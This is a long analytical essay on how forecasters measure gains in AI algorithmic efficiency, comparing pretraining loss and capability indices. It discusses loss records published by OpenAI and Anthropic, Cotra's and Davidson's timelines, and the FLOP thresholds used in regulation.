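Researchers also disagree about the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as fixed and at most twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain rises with compute. If that is right, even more of past progress depended on scale.

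The algorithmic improvements that help most at scale may also take the most compute to find and validate, as Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, drawing on work by Sanderson's team. A laboratory limited to runs of 10^15 FLOP would have rejected the new algorithm in the two-power-law example.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

Forecasters often multiply the gains from separate inventions. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the four components that separate the Retro transformer from the modern one, they got 3.55. Changing all four together gave only 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. (Other ways of reading the same curves put the measured gain at about 6.)

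Components from the same period may work better together. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a mechanic who swapped old parts into a modern car one at a time would overestimate the value of each new part.

Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. Multiplying the gains they measured separately for data and model recipes gives 1.9-fold a year, but comparing the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025 gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The two figures can differ because effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute.

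A gain in one part of training can also matter less once another part dominates the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add together:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If each process takes half the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient reduces the total compute from 1 to 0.505. The overall gain is just under twofold, and no further improvement to that process can raise it above twofold.

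### The choice of reference algorithm

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over dense transformers stays at twofold, assuming the mixture-of-experts gain is fixed. A forecaster could therefore measure rapid growth in effective compute relative to an LSTM even when current methods had not improved.

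With a radically new approach, the size of a measured gain would depend much more on the unit. In one forum discussion, a participant imagined an approach in which doubling the compute improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today. If researchers made that approach twice as efficient, they would record a twofold gain in its own units and a thousandfold gain in the old ones. A gain of ten orders of magnitude in effective compute, measured in the old units, would be only a tenfold gain in the new ones.

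Another participant found this confusing, because any increase in capability is by definition an increase in effective compute. That is true when effective compute is measured relative to the old approach, but this measurement would be a poor guide to how hard the next improvement will be, because researchers would be working on the new approach.

### Gains that don't carry forward

Some efficiency improvements help only the models in use at the time. A forum critic compared them to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying those gains would wrongly suggest that the farm's total fruit harvest had grown a thousandfold. An analyst who multiplies yearly gains in efficiency may be making the same mistake.

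Data filtering may be one such case. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became less useful with more compute, until using all the text was best. A filter that doubled efficiency in 2019 might therefore contribute nothing to a much larger run in 2026. Poor measurement can also produce an apparent gain that doesn't last. According to the critic, an apparent twofold gain in the report on the OLMo 2 model disappeared once its developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

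The critic cited a comparison of an improved transformer with the original design on the same data, which found a fivefold gain after six years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Another participant replied that transformers, Chinchilla's proportions and many smaller changes still help at larger scales, and that gains between some pairs of models in Ho and colleagues' data were about fourfold a year. Those pairs show that gains can compound for a year or two, while the fivefold figure is probably too low because it leaves out better data and mixture-of-experts designs. We cannot determine from either how much of a 2014 improvement still helps a frontier model.

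The gain also differs between easy and hard tasks. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73. Byrnes's rough explanation for the 600-fold saving is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

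Only the factors for algorithms and data clearly belong in a forecaster's G. Their product is 40, or about 1.7-fold a year, and they measure progress towards a level of ability that developers reached in 2019.

Harder tasks may need methods that don't work at all in small models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers strengthens whatever a model did when it succeeded, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves one problem in ten will produce about a hundred successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in a million will probably produce none.

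Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on models the size of GPT-2. Such a method may help only a little on easy questions, while older methods might fail on hard ones with any affordable amount of compute, as in Yudkowsky's test of old methods. Forethought expects the gain from this kind of training to depend strongly on scale, but knows of no study that measures it as a function of compute.

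### Bias in the historical record

The record of published models has a further problem, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyses this with a simplified version of the formula of Ho and colleagues that considers only training data:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

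L is the loss, D the amount of data and t the time in years. The term ε measures how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. The fit omits ε because the analyst cannot observe it. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is β_year ÷ β.

The direction of the error depends on how ε is related to D. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress. But a developer with excellent algorithms might take the lead without much data and have no reason to use more. The fit would then overestimate progress.

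The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is divided by β, the rate they calculate could be about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to their whole estimate, the gain would be 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

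Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher assigns the compute and the algorithm. But researchers have published such experiments only at small scales, where a scale-dependent gain may not show up. Forecasters therefore have to choose between biased evidence about large runs and less biased evidence about small ones.

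### Extrapolating past rates

Byrnes argues that the exponential trend in Ho and colleagues' data is mostly an artefact. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made their models larger. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold by 2025 because of scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show another tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms had not changed.

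Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's proportions, Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. (This excludes better data and methods for handling long texts.)

Developers did not vary compute independently of the date, so the fit could show progress even if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. A commenter objected that the fit should show no progress in that case, because the data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times and scales.

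Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, which would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes suspects some double counting. For example, a company using 60 percent of its chips' peak speed might buy more chips and drop to 40 percent because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If it then rewrites its software to return to 60 percent, it might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who counts the new chips at 60 percent of peak has already included that gain. Such gains are also limited, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's peak speed.

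Epoch AI accepts much of this in an essay by the person who led the study that Byrnes criticises. Epoch agrees that scaling up a few inventions could account for much of the measured progress, and calls Whitfill's argument potentially devastating. But it hesitates to rely heavily on a single paper with small experiments, and notes that 2.23-fold a year is well below its best guess of tenfold for all kinds of training.

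Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent inventions cannot explain this improvement, though better data might. Kaplan's later report on the 2026 Claude models strengthens the point.

To separate out the effect of scale, Forethought asks how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, it would have grown 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that progress would still have come from replacing LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar estimates from the same team, with pretraining efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

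Forecasts usually treat growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency as separate inputs, but in these results efficiency growth depends partly on compute growth. The estimate that the gain over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year assumes that the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year. If that compute grew by only 0.9 doublings a year, as in the simplified forecast, the same relationship would imply that the gain grows about 24 percent a year. A forecaster who expects growth in compute spending to slow should therefore also lower the projected rate of algorithmic progress, at least for the part that depends on scale.

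Extrapolating from past progress could also lead forecasters to expect too little. Forethought suggests thinking of each new scale as opening a pool of algorithms that didn't work, or weren't noticeably better, at smaller scales. Researchers with 10^32 FLOP might find improvements that nobody could detect with 10^27. The new pool could be richer or poorer than earlier ones, and past rates of progress provide little evidence about which.

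This uncertainty affects the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms without more compute. Epoch AI now considers this less likely than it used to, but doesn't rule it out. Improvements in data may need less additional compute, and automated researchers might find methods that people have missed.

Policies that limit compute look more effective if most gains from better algorithms depend on scale. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that the cap would remain effective for longer than that rate implies, so the restrictions on research would be less necessary.

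The opposite policy, letting training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP while slowing research on algorithms, would be harder to maintain. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a poor implementation of it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2026 training scales, and researchers would soon notice the gain.

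## Using loss and benchmark scores to set the conversion

To calculate a gain in efficiency, analysts compare two amounts of computation that produce equally good models, so they have to decide what makes models equally good. Most use either pretraining loss or a capability index, and these two measures can give very different conversions for the same pair of models.

To measure loss, a researcher takes a text the model has never seen and looks up the probability the model assigned, at each position, to the token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Some companies publish the loss as "log-perplexity".

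A capability index comes from a finished model's test scores, so it reflects everything the developer did to the model, while loss reflects only pretraining.

### A training requirement from a scaling law

A forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model from the model's loss instead of from comparisons with the brain. In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which does this using a scaling law. It assumes that a model would be transformative if it could write scientific papers that experts could not tell from real ones. The forecaster then works out how low the model's loss would have to be for it to write such papers.

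The scaling law gives the total loss, L, and the part that no model could remove, E. If E really is the unpredictability of human text, the difference L − E measures how far the model's predictions are from a perfect imitation. It is also roughly the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and wants to reach nine to one. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, so the judge must read 2.2 ÷ (L − E) tokens. A human judge reads less efficiently and needs S times as many:

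K = S × 2.2 ÷ (L − E)

K is the amount of text a human expert needs to identify the model, and S is the slowdown factor. Epoch AI polled its staff for both. Their 80 percent range for K was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. (A typical scientific paper has about 5,600.) Their median for S was 53. Putting these middle values into the formula gives

L − E = 53 × 2.2 ÷ 21,000 = 0.0055

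For the model with 100 billion parameters in the first section, the same difference was 0.157, about 28 times as large.

The last step is to find the training run that uses the least compute to reach this loss. With the constants Epoch AI used for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, that run would need about 9 × 10^14 parameters, 2 × 10^18 tokens and 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP.

That figure is extremely sensitive to its inputs because loss falls so slowly as computation grows. Multiplying K by ten multiplies the requirement by about three million, and varying K alone across the staff's range moves the requirement from 3 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^40 FLOP. Epoch AI called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input, and moving it between the staff's 15th and 85th percentiles changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published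 a year later reduce the central case by a factor of about 140, to 8 × 10^31 FLOP.

The extrapolation also spans ten orders of magnitude, from Chinchilla's training compute to 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP. The original and corrected fits differ in E by roughly 0.13, more than 20 times the gap the method is meant to measure.

This requirement is still algorithm-specific, although it does not depend on any estimate of brain FLOP/s. The scaling law describes how one kind of transformer improves when developers train it in one way on internet text, and a better design would have different constants. Epoch AI therefore expressed the requirement in FLOP at the efficiency of 2023 algorithms. To compare it with Cotra's figures, a forecaster would have to multiply it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and 2023, which is about 20-fold at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

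For budgets after 2023, Epoch AI started from the rate of progress in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. It then multiplied this rate by a factor, again from a staff poll, for how much faster or slower progress towards a transformative model might be. It capped the total gain, with a median limit of about five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI treated the compute requirement as a soft upper bound. A model that imitates scientists perfectly could do their work, but so might a model that an expert could tell from a scientist by its punctuation. Developers may also find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a huge model to predict text. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models that write one token at a time remained the dominant approach.

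To correct for this, Epoch AI moved every estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, reducing the distance in orders of magnitude to five-sevenths of its original value. That fraction is a judgement, and it would lower the central case above from 10^34.1 to 10^31.5 FLOP (3 × 10^31), a factor of nearly 400. Epoch AI also reduced the probability of requirements around 10^25 FLOP or lower, because the largest training run by 2023 was about that size and had not produced a transformative model.

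### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

A forecaster could check such extrapolations against the losses of the largest models, but companies usually keep those secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to set common limits with it.

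OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Loss then changed little for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model of November 2026 reached 0.732.

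Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

We can't conclude that algorithms improved seven times as fast. To turn a fall in loss into effective compute, an analyst has to know how much extra computation would have produced the same fall with unchanged algorithms. If the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.18), as in the fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, then a fall from L₁ to L₂ is equivalent to multiplying training compute by

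((L₁ − E) ÷ (L₂ − E))^(1/0.18)

OpenAI has not published E for its code. The table applies the formula to the drop in loss from 0.902 for OpenAI's 2025 model o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Assumed E | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.3 | 4.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 11-fold |
| 0.7 | 770-fold |

The exponent is just as uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues' older relationship, which has no irreducible loss term and a much smaller exponent, gives a factor of 29. Both exponents come from ordinary text and may be different for code.

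The analyst must then divide the result by the growth in physical compute to get the gain in efficiency. If effective compute grew 11-fold and OpenAI used five times as many FLOP, efficiency rose 2.2-fold. OpenAI's chart plots losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. The most useful missing experiment would be to train models of different sizes with one recipe and test them all on the same code. OpenAI could then estimate both E and the exponent from the losses.

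Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's test set is small, and that the chart may not correct for the different ways GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, because developers now train models on more code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. Evidence from other companies' models, discussed below, suggests that the choice of text matters little, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on its models.

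### Did delayed research arrive at once?

Loss can fall suddenly even if research has not sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving together. OpenAI could then have applied that backlog of ordinary improvements while using computing power that its earlier problems had left idle. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

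gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. The slow period fits the account. If E is 0.5, a fall of 0.022 a year from 0.90 corresponds to effective compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, and even with E at 0.7 the figure is 1.9-fold. That is well below the 4.2-fold yearly growth in physical compute that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for the largest runs, so OpenAI probably was not scaling its pretraining at the usual pace. After the bend, a fall of 0.156 a year from the same starting point would correspond to 16-fold growth a year if E is 0.5.

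If a backlog caused the jump, the average rate over the whole period predicts future progress better than the rate since February. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the recent rate, in about nine months at the average rate, and in about a year and a half at the old rate.

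### Loss levels at different companies

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's losses. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.279 in February 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

These numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models predict text better, because each company tested its models on its own code, and one company's code may be much more repetitive than the other's. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

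Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total loss of 900 over the whole passage. If one company's software splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the losses per token are

900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

900 ÷ 1,500 = 0.60

The formula for effective compute would turn this difference into a large gain even though the models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this, and several OpenAI employees said the adjustment would be easy. The companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had trained on.

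oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even that needs care, because the same change in tokenisation rescales a slope as well as a level. It is safer to compare each company with its own past. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. That is a speed-up of 2.4 times, against OpenAI's 7.1. It is based on two pairs of models, but it suggests that a backlog at OpenAI was not the only reason losses fell faster in 2026.

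### Equal losses with unequal scores

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it a poor basis for limits on AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and scores on that index diverge sharply from the losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
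|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss. With E at 0.5, the difference is equivalent to about 3 percent more training compute. On the index, o3 scores 22 points higher. If a tenfold increase in training compute with unchanged algorithms adds ten points, that gap is equivalent to 10^2.2, or about 160 times as much training compute. OpenAI trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, which improved its answers without improving its base model's predictions.

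The two measures also rank models differently. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. As 机器之心 points out, a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

Loss could still be used if the index rose by a predictable amount at each level of loss, but that amount has grown over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training, corrected for tokenisation, and used that loss and the finished model's release date to predict Epoch AI's index.

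At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52 percent, 95 percent interval 35 to 75) did not come from lower loss. The result barely changed whether Ivanov used web text, code or a mixture. Ivanov acknowledges that closed models may differ. The yearly rise at a fixed loss also covers everything that improved after pretraining, including longer reasoning.

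The choice of measure also affects when progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. After OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's effective compute grew throughout this period when measured by the index, but when measured by loss it hardly grew for almost three years and then jumped.

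Individual companies' records support the idea that reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration in the index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the 2024 change came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. AI agents that help with research, which many people credit for Anthropic's acceleration, were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

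### The weaknesses of an index

A capability index captures gains that loss misses, but its score depends on which tests it includes. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's give different results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more programming and more agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's top scores. If so, a model that improved only at programming would show a larger efficiency gain on Anthropic's index.

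Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that measured progress depends on the tests used. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, which relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them easy to use for reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect.

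Index points also have no natural size. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistical model that produced them. A rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Loss has a fixed unit, but equal falls in loss don't necessarily bring equal improvements in ability either.

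The spacing of the points matters little if a model trained with the old algorithms has reached the score in question. If none has, the analyst has to extend the old algorithms' curve, as the sixfold yearly estimate does with a straight line, and the distance depends on the spacing.

Loss is easier to manipulate than a benchmark index. A developer facing a limit could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, to report a worse loss with little harm to the finished product. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. To make a model look worse on an index, a developer would usually have to sell a worse model or lie about its scores. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with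 more reinforcement learning. This would further weaken the relationship between loss and ability, and a conversion based on past losses would underestimate the new models.

### Reasoning at runtime

Part of the rise in index scores comes from computation that developers use after training. The earlier model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By the 2N rule, an answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP. The model may then do much better on hard problems, although its parameters and training compute are the same.

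The developer has only moved computation to runtime, but an analyst who plots the two scores against training compute would find a gain in efficiency. For a billion questions, the short answers would take 10^23 FLOP in total and the long ones 10^25, about 17 times as much as the training run.

Runtime reasoning therefore violates the assumption that capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A usable conversion has to specify how much computation the model may use per answer and hold that amount constant between the old and new algorithms. Published scores often don't meet these requirements. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones, so some of the difference between the companies may come from runtime settings.

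Loss avoids this problem because, as OpenAI found, written reasoning does not reduce it. But this means that loss leaves out an ability that a transformative model would probably use. Past data also can't easily separate the effects of runtime reasoning from those of better training. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of each other. They also depend on each other, since a model gains little from 50,000 tokens of reasoning unless training has taught it to use them.

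### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

To convert any of these scores into an efficiency gain, an analyst also needs the models' training compute. The best recent evidence from a leading company is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

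But the disclosure gives an upper limit for an unspecified group of models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could each have used more than 10^26 FLOP and the disclosure would still be true. An analyst therefore can't safely combine the limit with Anthropic's lowest loss or highest index score. Even for a model below the limit, the analyst would learn only the minimum efficiency gain, since some runs used considerably less than the limit.

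The limit also covers only the run that produced each model, not the large amounts of computation Anthropic uses for experiments and for generating training data. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. If so, a forecast that compares a requirement with the largest affordable run would depend almost entirely on its estimate of algorithmic progress.

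Regulators face the same difficulty. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models need extra safety measures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that a threshold based only on FLOP can miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, better algorithms would offset that tenfold reduction in about 15 months. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this would take a little over two years.

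## How the choice of measure moved published forecasts

Cotra's 2020 forecast used most of these conversions, some of which can now be checked. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her own median was 2050 and that she moved it to 2040 in 2022. She also published conservative and aggressive inputs in 2020, which gave medians of 2090 and 2040 respectively.

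Scott Alexander, writing in 2026, thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible because most forecasts of human-level AI had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It is too early to check Cotra's date, and those forecasts often concern a different event from hers, which was AI that would raise the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. One forum commenter who applies that definition still finds a median of about 2050 reasonable.

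### From a requirement to a date

The medium-horizon case shows how Cotra's inputs produce a date. It requires 3 × 10^34 in 2020 FLOP. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and by her 2022 estimate of hardware prices each dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP:

10^9 × 3.8 × 10^18 = 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

The requirement is about eight million times larger, a gap of 22.9 doublings. Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve this requirement every two years from 2020, which supplies 2.5 doublings by 2025. After that, spending contributes 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper hardware 0.4 and algorithms 0.5:

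(22.9 − 2.5) ÷ 1.4 = 14.6 years

A developer could therefore afford the run in mid-2039. The full model gave a later median partly because Cotra put a lot of probability on larger requirements, up to 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

The price per FLOP used here is lower than her original one. By 2022, NVIDIA's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had started from, large companies were paying a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and developers were using about half of each chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes give 6 to 14 times as many FLOP per dollar. At 1.4 doublings a year, that accounts for two or three years, so most of the ten-year move in her median must have come from other changes.

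Cotra had little evidence on how fast algorithms improve. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. They also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. Christiano told her that a 2013 review of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has trained, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

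In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Ajeya Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She expected many readers to change her input for algorithmic progress.

A 16-month halving time is a gain of 1.7-fold a year, and a halving time of two and a half years, the middle of her range, is a gain of 1.3-fold. Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain a year. On a logarithmic scale, her lengthening of the halving times accounts for about 30 percent of the difference between her rate and Epoch AI's. The rest is the difference between the image-classifier rate and Epoch AI's estimate.

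### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement but let AI speed up its own development. It uses two numbers measured in effective compute. One is the training compute for an AI that could do every cognitive task people are paid for, which Davidson put at 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms. The other is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of that figure to the compute for an AI that could do 20 percent of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's central estimate of the gap was 10^4, so 20 percent automation would take 10^32 FLOP.

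In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. Once it can do 6 percent of them, investors see its potential and spend much more. AI also does a growing share of research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. With Davidson's preferred settings, AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040. Alexander gives 2043 as the model's median, ten years before the 2053 he gives for Cotra's.

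A single scale for all tasks can produce odd results. One critic read the model's code and found that it calculates every level of automation from the same two numbers:

| Share of tasks | FLOP with 2022 algorithms, gap of 10^4 | The same, if full automation needs 10^39 and the gap is 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
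| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |

The last column shows what happens if someone decides that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought but doesn't change their mind about the 20 percent level. The easiest tasks become about twelve times easier, and the surge of investment comes two and a half years earlier. Believing that the hardest tasks are harder doesn't justify either change. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower levels fixed, the effect disappeared.

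### Crox's check of the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data that Epoch AI had since collected. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Algorithms had improved threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold they had forecast. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for developers training their models for longer.

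Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time to close it, in years, is 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth factor).

| Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (expected) | 1.3 (expected) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (expected) | 4.7 | 18 |
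| 2.8 (expected) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.3 | 13 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone saves nine of the ten years. Starting from 2020, the first row ends around 2042 and the last around 2032.

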